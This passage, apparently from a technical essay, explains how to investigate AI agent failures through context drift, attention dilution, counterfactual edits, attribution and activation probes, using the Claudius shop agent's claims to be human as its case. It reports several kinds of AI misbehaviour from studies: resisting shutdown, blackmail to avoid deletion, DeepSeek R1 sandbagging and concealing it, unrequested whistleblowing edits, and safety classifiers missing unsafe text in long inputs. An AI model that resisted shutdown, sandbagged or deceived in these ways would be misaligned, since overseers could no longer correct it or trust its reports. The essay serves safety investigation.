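and took a negative $b$ as a sign of such a force. Without reminders, $b$ was −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. But pure noise also gives a negative slope. If each turn's difference were an independent random value around a fixed average $\mu$, the expected change would be $\mu-D_t$, and $b$ would be exactly −1. The figure for the 70B model is close to this, so it shows no accumulation from turn to turn, but no clear pull back to a stable level either.

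The conversations were also only about eight to ten turns long. In the invented example above, the probability of the behaviour stays below 2% for the first ten examples, so someone who measured only those ten would call the behaviour stable. The probability given by the belief-updating formula also levels off, but only after the behaviour has changed.

Longer tests offer some evidence that drift levels off. Salmani and Lewis found that safety declined more slowly after the first few replies in hostile conversations. But the models were already much less safe by then, so drift that levels off may still be harmful.

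### Agents, and the problem of recovery

Evidence from many models and tasks, including agents that use tools, supports the general idea that a context full of some behaviour makes more of it likely. The exact formula has much less support. It comes from models of modest size that answered questions with a few fixed options, in contexts where all the examples pointed the same way. For an agent, it is unclear what counts as an example. A message in which Claudius mentions a phone call might be one example of human behaviour, half of one, or none. Nobody has estimated the prior odds that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would claim to be human, or how fast evidence would shift them.

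The account does make a claim that saved contexts could test. Human-sounding material should have built up in Claudius's context before it claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace, and replays from points with more of this material should produce such claims more often. If a fresh context produced them just as often, accumulated evidence would not be the explanation. (Researchers can also look for a drift away from the Assistant character in a model's activations, which is a separate measurement.)

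Recovery is harder to explain with the formula. As fitted, it includes only evidence in favour of the behaviour, and $N$ never falls, so the probability cannot fall either. Real agents often recover. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop software, including agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, and in 172 of those cases the record doesn't show the agent recognising the error. But most such errors are more like typing in the wrong box than claiming to have a human body, and the software often shows at once that something is wrong.

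The broader Bayesian account can explain recovery more easily. Evidence against the behaviour can accumulate, as when employees told Claudius that it could not wear clothes, although Claudius responded by emailing security. Old evidence can also drop out of the context, which would have happened regularly if the shop kept the 30,000-token limit from Vending-Bench.

The April Fool's story suggests another possibility. If someone had altered Claudius to believe it was human, its messages about the blazer and the signed contract are what an AI in that position would have written, so they would no longer be evidence that a person was running the shop. To represent this, a formula with only two options, human and AI, would need a third, an AI that someone has tricked. This explanation fits well, but it is easy to find one that fits after the fact. The saved contexts could at least rule out a simpler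 explanation, that Claudius recovered because the claims about the blazer had dropped out of its context. If the claims were still there when it went back to normal, that explanation is wrong.

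## Possible cause: instructions and facts lose their influence

A model's behaviour can also change because an old instruction no longer has much effect, even if nothing in the conversation contradicts it. Claudius's system prompt included the sentence "You are a digital agent", but by 31 March the context also held many pages of orders, emails and complaints. If that sentence was still in the context, and had not been lost to compaction or a bug, an investigator would want to know whether it was still affecting the model's behaviour.

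### How attention dilutes

A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model computes a score for every token so far, which reflects how relevant that token is to the current one. It converts the scores to weights that add up to one, then takes a weighted average of the information it holds about those tokens. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its weight is

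$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose one token matters, and its score exceeds the scores of the other $N-1$ tokens by 8. Its weight is

$$a=\frac{e^8}{e^8+(N-1)},\qquad e^8\approx 2{,}981.$$

Among 1,000 tokens, the token gets $2{,}981/3{,}980$, or about 75% of the weight. Among 100,000, it gets $2{,}981/102{,}980$, or about 3%. Its score is the same in both cases, but in the second it shares the weight with about 100 times as many tokens, an effect called attention dilution. To keep 75% of the weight among 100,000 tokens, it would need an advantage of 12.6. In general, the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of $N$, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains.

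A rival token reduces the relevant token's share of attention far more than an ordinary token does. If another of the 1,000 tokens also scores 8 above the rest, it gets as much weight as 2,981 ordinary tokens, and the relevant token's share drops from 75% to 43%.

These sums only illustrate one attention head. Each layer of a model has many heads, and each head computes its own scores. One head may still put most of its weight on an instruction when the others give it little. Earlier layers can also copy information from an instruction into later tokens, so the model may use that information without attending to the original sentence. Even a small weight can be enough for an instruction to have an effect if the rest of the average contains nothing relevant.

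Scores can also be scaled with input length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies them by a factor proportional to $\log N$. In the example, this would raise the token's advantage from 8 among 1,000 tokens to 13.3 among 100,000, giving it 86% of the weight. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) found that the entropy of one model's attention rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats as its input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. This is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1,180 tokens instead of 85. Sharpening the scores as the input grew substantially reduced the resulting loss in retrieval.

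### Position in the context

A model also needs to know where tokens are. Many models use rotary position embedding, which groups the numbers used in computing a score into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, a pair that turns by $\theta$ per position contributes

$$r\cos\bigl((m-n)\theta+\phi\bigr)$$

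to the score, where $r$ and $\phi$ depend on the content of the two tokens. Only the distance $m-n$ matters, not the positions themselves. Some pairs turn quickly and separate neighbouring words. Others turn so slowly that they may not complete a full turn within the longest training text. Greater distances then produce angles that the model has never learned to interpret, and if long distances were merely rare in training, it has had little practice with them.

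*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows how much unfamiliar distances can matter. Liu hid a fact in a long context, asked for it at the end, and blocked the model from attending to the filler while still counting the filler's positions. The filler could then take no attention, but the fact stayed just as far from the question. At 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell to about 50%, compared with at least 96% when the same filler was visible. An even smaller model from the same family lost much less accuracy. Real texts do not contain such empty gaps, so the result is little evidence of how much length hurts in practice.

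The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* reported the best-known position effect. Models reliably found information at the beginning or end of a long context but often ignored it in the middle, according to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *FocuSFT* (2026) notes that tokens at both ends receive more attention regardless of relevance, partly because models direct surplus attention to the first few tokens. This bias should favour a system prompt, which comes at the start, over an instruction that a user gives on the third day of a two-week job, which later ends up in the middle of the context.

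However, the effect depends on the test. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested a fact at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. It did find that all 18 models became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Accuracy fell faster when the question was less similar to the answer, or when the context included wrong statements that resembled the answer.

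### Is there a sudden threshold?

A gradual loss of attention could still produce a sudden failure. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until the selected heads gave the fact less than about 35% of their attention, then its errors rose steeply. Liu did not change the attention to see whether the errors followed, so the loss of attention may not have caused them.

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, report that Qwen2.5-7B's answers became much worse once a text passed a certain length. They asked the model 1,000 questions about texts of different lengths and scored the answers by F1, which measures how well the words match a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.556 for texts that filled 40% of the 128,000-token context window and 0.302 for texts that filled 50%, and it did not recover at greater lengths.

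There are good reasons to doubt that cliff. Wang and colleagues used each text at its original length, so the questions at 40% and 50% of the window are about different texts, and the longer texts may simply be harder. Most of the longer texts come from a collection of film scripts and books, and the books tend to be longer than the scripts. Five detection methods gave a threshold near 43%, but four of them searched only between 30% and 60%. The paper also reports that its short passages average 1,000 tokens, which is under 1% of the window, yet plots them at 5–10%. It proposes dilution and position encoding as causes without measuring either.

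### A harmful passage among harmless ones

The most detailed evidence for dilution comes from safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, August 2026) tested 15 of them (13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting). It hid a short passage with a known label in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words.

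On average, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell from 73% to 23%. WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to 0.1%, partly because some of its outputs did not follow the required format. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B declined least, from 84% to 69%. Accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average, so most of the classifiers were increasingly labeling everything safe.

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% in the matching test with Wikipedia text. The comparison is imperfect because the copies also give the classifier many more chances to notice the passage, but it shows that length alone accounts for the smaller part of the loss.

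They then looked inside six of the classifiers. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five, while the share on the Wikipedia text rose. The classifiers' scores for "unsafe" also fell relative to their scores for "safe", and they detected unsafe passages less often. The three measures remained correlated after the researchers corrected for length, at 0.65 between attention and scores and 0.83 between scores and detection.

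These correlations could have a common cause, so Chen and colleagues intervened. Showing the six classifiers only the unsafe passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Showing them an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the text did not cause the gain. They also multiplied the attention on the unsafe passage by eight in the 5% of heads that picked it out most consistently. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not improve it. Attention therefore has a causal role, but increasing it in these heads recovered only part of the loss.

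An investigator is better off splitting a month of messages before giving them to a classifier. Splitting each text into segments of at most 512 words, and flagging the text if any segment looked unsafe, recovered most of the loss on the longest texts. Classifying such short segments can miss harm that is visible only across many messages.

In Liu's tests, adding up to 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral filler barely affected Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance, which seems to contradict the dilution explanation. The model probably did well because Liu's question repeated the wording of the fact. The context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the question was about the secret code of the river. This close match probably gives the fact a very high score, so it would take a lot of added text to dilute it. A safety classifier has no such match to rely on, because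 its instructions do not contain the wording of the harmful sentence.

Most instructions to an agent are closer to the classifier's case. For example, a customer who asks Claudius to bring something over does not repeat the words "digital agent".

### How the strongest models of 2026 do

By 2026, developers had moved on to harder tests. MRCR fills the context with a conversation that contains several similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third poem about the same subject. In GraphWalks, the context describes a network of nodes with meaningless names. The model has to list either the nodes that link directly to a given node or all those a set number of steps away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, gives MRCR scores with eight similar requests, and Anthropic published the GraphWalks scores in June:

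| Model | Task | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar requests | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Similar requests | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Direct links | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Direct links | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several steps | 73.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Several steps | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The longer contexts reach about a million tokens. The shorter ones are 256,000 to 512,000 tokens for similar requests and about 256,000 for the network tasks.

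The best models can now find almost anything in a million tokens when asked, even among similar items, but they still lose accuracy when they have to combine many pieces of information. However, Hong and colleagues had already pointed out that a longer context in GraphWalks also contains a bigger network, which makes the task itself harder. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has only a coding task, in which the model rebuilds existing programs using up to a million tokens of context. The model passed 87.6% of the tests. This task is closer to real work, but the score depends on programming skill as well as on how the model uses a long context.

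In all of these tests, the model is told what to look for. An agent has to apply an instruction at the right moment without a reminder, so instructions can lose their influence even when the model has a perfect retrieval score.

### Lost or outweighed

When an agent ignores an instruction, the instruction may have lost its influence, or something else in the context may outweigh it. The two cases look the same in a transcript but need different remedies. Repeating the instruction should restore its influence in the first case, but the second may require removing or correcting whatever outweighs it.

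Liu's experiment with rival statements is about the second case. When other statements gave the river different codes, accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 25% and 52%, depending on the model. The models still had the right code, but nothing in the text distinguished it from the others, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. A later message can also rightly outweigh an earlier one, as when a user changes a budget. But OpenAI writes that earlier models sometimes mistook a message meant to steer the work for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints.

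One way to tell the cases apart is to continue from the saved context and ask the model what its instructions were. If it cannot answer, the instruction has probably been lost. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the question may supply words that make the instruction easy to find. Some agents in the simulated investment fund could identify their goal but still failed to act on it.

Restating the instruction at the end of the context works the other way round. If the behaviour continues, lost influence is an unlikely explanation, because the instruction is now recent and nothing has diluted it. If the behaviour stops, either explanation could be right, because restating the instruction also adds evidence in favour of following it.

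Deleting the instruction gives a more direct answer. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of replays on its first day and 50% without the rule in its context. Two weeks later it breaks the rule in 50% of replays. These invented figures show what deletion would do under each explanation:

| Saved context | Rule present | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1% | 50% |
| Two weeks later, rule lost | 50% | 50% |
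| Two weeks later, rule outweighed | 50% | 99% |

Deleting the rule changes nothing if it has lost its influence. If the rule is instead outweighed by other influences, it still lowers the log odds of the behaviour by 4.6, as much as it did on the first day, and deleting it raises the rate to 99%. In real cases, the rule may have weakened while the influences against it have grown stronger.

Dilution by length alone is a poor explanation for Claudius's behavior. If the shop kept the 30,000-token limit from Vending-Bench, the context was probably about as long on 30 March and 2 April as it was during the episode, so its length cannot explain why the claims started or stopped. The employees who objected to the blazer also, in effect, ran a rough version of the restatement test, because they reminded Claudius of what it was, and that reminder sat near the end of its context. The episode did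 not end at once, which suggests that something was influencing Claudius more than the sentence in the system prompt, though a customer's objection may influence a model less than its deployer's instructions do.

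## Testing possible causes by editing the context

The most direct way to look for a trigger is a counterfactual edit, in which the investigator changes something in a saved context, replays the next step and checks whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent. A simple example is deleting a rule. The method works equally well on a customer's complaint, a line in the system prompt or one of the model's own notes.

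### From a hypothesis to a comparison of rates

An investigator needs a hypothesis that predicts how a particular edit to the context would change the model's behavior. "The quarrel confused Claudius" is too vague to predict much. A more specific hypothesis might be that Claudius claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace because an employee had told it that Sarah did not exist. If so, Claudius should make the claim less often when the context is edited so that the employee accepts the story about Sarah. The investigator makes only that edit, samples many replies from the original and edited contexts, and compares how often the claim appears. The investigator then tests rival hypotheses in the same way.

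The test has to compare how often the behaviour occurs in the original and edited versions. In older uses of counterfactual explanation, such as credit scoring, one changed input can be enough to explain a decision, as when a bank would have approved a loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that this does not work for language models, because running the same prompt again may change the output anyway. A single edited replay without a blazer in it therefore doesn't show that the edit made the difference. Even 30 replies per version give only a rough answer. If a behaviour occurs half the time in both versions, chance alone will produce a gap of 25 percentage points or more about one time in 20.

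How to remove something is a choice too. Deleting a message shortens the context and can leave the next reply with nothing to answer. Goethals and colleagues mostly replace words with underscores, which show the model that something was there. A neutral message of similar length avoids both problems but brings in content of its own. A second edit, about as disruptive but irrelevant to the hypothesis, helps to show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance. For Claudius, the edits might look like this:

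| Hypothesis | Edit | Comparison edit |
|---|---|---|
| The "home office" suggested a human shopkeeper | Put a data centre in its place | Change the name of the business |
| The objection about Sarah provoked the later claims | Have the employee accept the story | Have the employee object in other words |
| The false statement about using email caused confusion | Say correctly that messages go through Slack | Reword the description of another tool |

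If changing the business's name had reduced the claims as much as removing the home office did, the first hypothesis would have lost its support.

### An automated version

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the whole procedure in a pipeline called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed while the investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, the investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and has another model answer the question for every response. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

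One investigation tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on a function called randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, max, rounds down and adds its second parameter, min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the multiplication and rounding give 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names multiplier and offset also suppressed the error, but upper and lower produced it, which is evidence against the idea that any new names make the model read the code more carefully. Gemma was evidently relying on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

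Other triggers were just as small. A model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when "love" replaced "hooked on". Another model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt required it to reply with "NO other text", so it could not mention that the file was missing.

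An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator and the judge, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Thinking of hypotheses may be the easier part of the work. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and for each behaviour the reported cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. They rely on the measured results of the experiments and not on the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. (They also used the experiments to test tools that read activations and to train models to predict their own behaviour.)

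To check the edits, a separate agent received only a description of each one and carried it out afresh. It reproduced the result about 90% of the time. About a tenth of the edits had changed more than one thing. Some behaviour was too unstable to be worth explaining. In one story, for example, the heroine's name changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. The name of Claudius's imaginary contact at Andon Labs may be unstable in the same way. An investigator could probably find an edit that changed that name, but it would not help explain Claudius's claim about the blazer.

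CHIVE has so far worked only on short contexts and common behaviour. Most of its prompts were no longer than 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, and the behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of responses. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time, a batch of 30 responses will contain no examples of it in about three cases out of four. Restarting later in the episode, when the behaviour has become likely, avoids this problem, but by then the model has already written replies that depend on the earlier messages.

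### Behaviour with several causes

In 2026, Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training programme, published case studies in model forensics, the investigation of why a model did something worrying. In one, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files was a legal review revealing that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning to the email, which Aditya and Gerson call whistleblowing. They then changed one aspect of the scenario at a time, and afterwards several together:

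| Change to the scenario | Runs with whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Ethical content removed (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| No mention of an automated workflow | 51% |
| Investors face no risk | 54% |
| A legal assessment says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |
| Nothing troubling in the legal review | 0% |

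In the original scenario, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered whistleblowing by six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After Aditya and Gerson had removed several other factors, including the suggestion that the company was misleading investors, the same move cut whistleblowing from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested only single changes would therefore have concluded that ethics mattered most and that the country hardly mattered. Because percentages can exaggerate or hide such differences, it helps to compare the log odds, which fell by about 0.3 in the original scenario and by about 2 in the stripped-down one. The second figure is imprecise because the 3% rate is so low, but the gap is large. The model probably had enough other reasons to warn the investors in the original scenario that removing one minor reason made little difference.

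Changing the email's recipient tested whether Kimi was objecting to surveillance in general or responding to the recipient's financial stake, which the table cannot show. Kimi found the same abuses each time, but it warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29% and its landlords in 11%. A general objection should lead to warnings whoever receives the email, so the recipient's financial stake evidently mattered.

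Aditya and Gerson warn that an edit rarely works as intended on the first attempt, so they recommend reading the edited runs. To check the switch from people to vehicles, they had the model attach a short justification to its changes. The share of justifications that mentioned ethics fell from 84% to 26%. The edit had therefore removed most of the ethical content but not all, so the drop from 65% to 35% may understate how much ethics contributed.

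Another of their cases resembles an agent reading its own old notes. While taking a maths test, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier instance of the same model explained that it had made the questions too easy, to hinder the use of such models in weapons. When R1 then had to report anything suspicious, it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, while other models' rates fell by half at most. The drop is too large to be explained by R1 finding its own note more believable, since it expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of runs in the original version and 16.6% in the edited one. Who wrote a note can therefore matter as much as what it contains. With Claudius's contexts, an investigator could keep the text about the April Fool's meeting, attribute it to an employee, and see whether the agent still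 returned to normal.

### What a change of wording proves

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown command to finish a set of maths problems. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the simpler explanation that the instructions conflicted. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would shut the machine down.

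Gemini ran the command at once in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the instructions warned that such a message might appear and told the model to comply, it did so in 84%. When they added that this took priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. The result was the same in a version where the shutdown meant that a newer model would replace it.

The clearer wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also told the model to go on calling the command. More importantly, a forceful new instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it. One reader objected under the post that the models may well recognise shutdown as an obstacle to their goals but give more weight to an explicit order. The researchers got closer to the cause with a control experiment that restored the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. The model complied every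 time. This change removed the conflict between shutting down and finishing the task without adding an order to obey. The result counts against a general drive to survive, but doesn't rule out resistance as a means of finishing a task.

The wording and position of an edit also affect whether it works. Palisade's clarifications worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It reports that the models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, so an edit that fails in one place might have succeeded in another.

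Removing words from the context avoids introducing a forceful new instruction. Hopman and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a human when they face deletion. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction was clearly a major trigger, but it can't explain the remaining 18%.

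### Searching a long transcript

The researchers in these studies started with a short list of possible causes, but someone investigating a 400-message transcript may not have one. Deleting each message in turn, with 30 runs per deletion, takes 12,000 runs, and testing all 79,800 pairs of messages the same way takes about 2.4 million. Caching helps less than in a plain replay, because the server has to reprocess everything after the deleted message for every edit. At the usual 5% significance level, about 20 of 400 deletions that have no effect will seem to matter.

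Repeated halving takes far fewer runs. The investigator deletes one half of the messages, then the other, keeps whichever half the behaviour depends on, and divides it again. Narrowing 400 messages to one takes nine rounds and about 540 runs. But this method assumes a single cause. If either of two messages is enough to produce the behaviour and they lie in different halves, the behaviour persists whichever half is deleted, and the search stops.

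*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television series' release date. A genuine announcement and a planted instruction in the context both give 22 April 2025, so deleting either one hardly affects the answer. Keeping only one passage at a time solves this problem but fails when the answer depends on two passages together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together imply that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does so alone.

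A different approach deletes many passages at once, at random, and works out afterwards which ones mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete each passage with a probability of one half and measure the probability $p$ that the model would still write its original reply. One pass over the known reply gives this probability. After several such deletions, they fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i,$$

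where $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is still there and 0 if it is not. The weight $w_i$ is the estimated influence of that passage. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so the method favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This works when only a handful of sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true for summaries and answers to questions.

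Random deletions handle two causes better than single deletions do, but they blur an important difference. Suppose a behaviour depends entirely on two messages:

| Test | Either message is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one of them | No change | Behaviour disappears |
| Keep only one of them | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears |
| Average effect of one of them under random deletion | 50 points | 50 points |

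The average effect is the same in both columns. An investigator who has found two influential messages this way still has to test each separately to learn how they combine.

For longer contexts, Wang and colleagues combine such scores with a more cautious form of halving. To find the five most influential of 400 messages, their method would split them into ten groups, keep the five highest-scoring groups, split each in two, and repeat. It would reach single messages after scoring about 70 groups, although one score may take many model calls. In one test it found 89% of the malicious texts that an attacker had planted among documents, and it did better than ContextCite on long contexts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the computation needed for each new case by training a small model once to predict the effects of deletions from attention weights.

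An attack planted in a document is much easier to trace than a gradual change of behaviour. If hundreds of messages in which Claudius wrote like a person had each contributed a little, a method that sets most messages' weights to zero would discard nearly all of them. It would be better to delete a random half of the human-sounding messages in one test and a random half of the other messages in a second, then compare the results. But deleting so many messages may leave the transcript so broken that the model responds to the gaps.

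These methods also explain the exact wording of the original reply rather than the behaviour. Deleting the message that inspired the red tie might make that reply far less likely, but Claudius might still promise to deliver in person, in a different outfit. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the two usual checks of such methods, which have the same limitation because they measure how well the scores account for the original response. An investigator can use the scores to pick likely causes with little compute, then test them by sampling new replies and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

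### Replies that depend on the deleted message

If an investigator deletes the message in which the employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, the next message in the transcript is still Claudius's threat to restock elsewhere. A model can infer from the threat that somebody has complained, so much of the objection's influence remains. Replaying only the final step would therefore make the objection look less important than it was.

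*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with this by tracing influence through the model's earlier output. In an invented example, the objection accounts directly for 10% of the influence on the claim about Evergreen Terrace. Claudius's angry reply accounts for 60%, and half of the influence on that reply came from the objection. The objection's total share is then

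$$0.10+0.60\times 0.50=0.40.$$

A method that ignored the angry reply's origins would give 10% instead of 40%. The calculation is only as accurate as the influence scores it uses, and adding and multiplying shares simplifies what a model does.

The alternative is to have the model regenerate everything after the edit. This captures the whole effect of the objection, but it creates a different episode, in which Claudius may never mention a contract and simulated customers have to stand in for the real ones. For a fair comparison, these runs should be compared with a second set of new runs that start from the same point, use the same simulated customers and keep the objection, rather than with the original transcript.

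Rewriting the later replies by hand so that they no longer mention the objection is a risky compromise. Pakhomov and colleagues' planning agents did worse after a rewritten history left out an error that was still in the grid. Investigators would also have to make the same changes to Claudius's emails and notes as to the conversation.

### What would this run have done?

Comparing rates across many runs shows how an edit changes the chances of a behavior. Accident investigators often want to know about one particular run, such as whether Claudius would have promised to deliver in person that morning if nobody had objected the day before. One approach is to keep the random part of the original run and change only the context.

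This is possible if the software samples by a method called Gumbel-max. For each possible token $v$ with probability $p_v$, it draws a random number $U_v$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then chooses the token with the highest value of

$$\log p_v+U_v.$$

Each token has exactly probability $p_v$ of being chosen, so outputs follow the same distribution as with any other way of sampling from these probabilities. But the model's probabilities and the randomness are now separate terms.

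For example, a model might choose between "emailed", with a probability of 60%, and "visited", with 40%, when their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.0. Adding each random number to the natural log of the word's probability gives totals of −0.31 and 0.08, so the model writes "visited", which has the higher total. If an edit lowers the probability of "visited" to 35%, the totals become −0.23 and −0.05, and the model still writes "visited". If an edit lowers it to 20%, the totals become −0.02 and −0.61, and the model writes "emailed". With the random numbers held fixed, the word changes only if the edit makes another word sufficiently more likely relative to the original.

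Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, treat the model's random numbers as known, because their own software produced them. Without a saved copy or a seed that recreates them, an investigator can only infer which values would have led to the observed tokens. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that many values would have, so the answer is again a range of possible runs. That range also depends on the assumed sampling method, because a different method could have given each token the same probability as the assumed one and still have responded differently to the edit.

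Reusing the original run's random numbers works best while the edited run stays close to the original. Each set of random numbers belongs to a position in the text, so one extra word shifts everything after it, and the numbers that originally chose the word "blazer" apply to a different choice. The meaning of a token can also change. Pona and colleagues imagine an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the edited version it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the random numbers favours option 2, even though the original choice was cautious. Their solution is to classify actions by meaning, such as cautious or bold, and fix the randomness for those categories instead of for tokens. This needs only samples from the model, but someone has to choose the categories.

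Randomness also comes from outside the model. Farzaneh and colleagues studied an agent that configured a simulated mobile network, and they estimated the network's random conditions from what had happened in the original run. Their predictions of data speeds under a different instruction had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running everything again. They could check this because they could rerun the simulated network with the same random seed. The Claudius episode can't be checked this way because it unfolded over many exchanges with several Anthropic employees, whose replies can't be reproduced from a seed.

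Ordinary rates can still put bounds on the answer. Suppose replays end in the promise to deliver in person 20% of the time with the objection, and 2% of the time with a neutral remark in its place. Of 1,000 possible sets of random numbers, 200 lead to the promise after the objection. Only 20 sets lead to it after the neutral remark, so at most 20 of the 200 do so in both cases. In at least 180 of the 200, or 90%, the promise would not have happened without the objection. This holds however the software turns random numbers into tokens. Smaller effects give a much weaker bound for a single run. By the same arithmetic, the fall from 65% to 35% in Kimi's whistleblowing means that at least 46% of the warnings depended on the ethical content, and possibly all of them did.

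## Reading the model's internal activity

Editing the context could show that the objection about Sarah made Claudius's later claims more likely, but not what the objection changed inside the model. To study that, researchers read the activations, which anyone with the model's weights can recompute from a saved context. They consist of thousands of numbers per token at every layer, so reading them takes a tool:

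| Tool | Takes in | Returns | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or direction | An activation | A score for one property | The activation contains information about that property |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features | Certain concepts are active at that token |
| Activation oracle | Activations from a stretch of text, and a question | An answer in words | A guess about what the activations represent |
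| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A description in words | The same kind of guess, without a question |
| Attribution graph | A prompt and one output token | A network of features and their estimated influence | A guess about the steps that led to that token |

None of these readings shows that the model used what the tool found, because a model can represent a fact without that representation affecting its output. To test for an effect, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

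### Finding the Assistant Axis

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w\cdot h$. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples, but they can also get a direction by subtracting one average activation from another.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used subtraction to find the axis that separates the Assistant from a model's other characters. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 275 roles, including consultant, teenager, ghost and swarm. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. They had another model judge whether each answer was in character, then averaged the activations over the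 answers that passed to get a vector for that role.

The direction along which these vectors differed most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. It ordered the roles in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, and the default assistant sat close to one end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the axis as

$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

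the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average of the role vectors.

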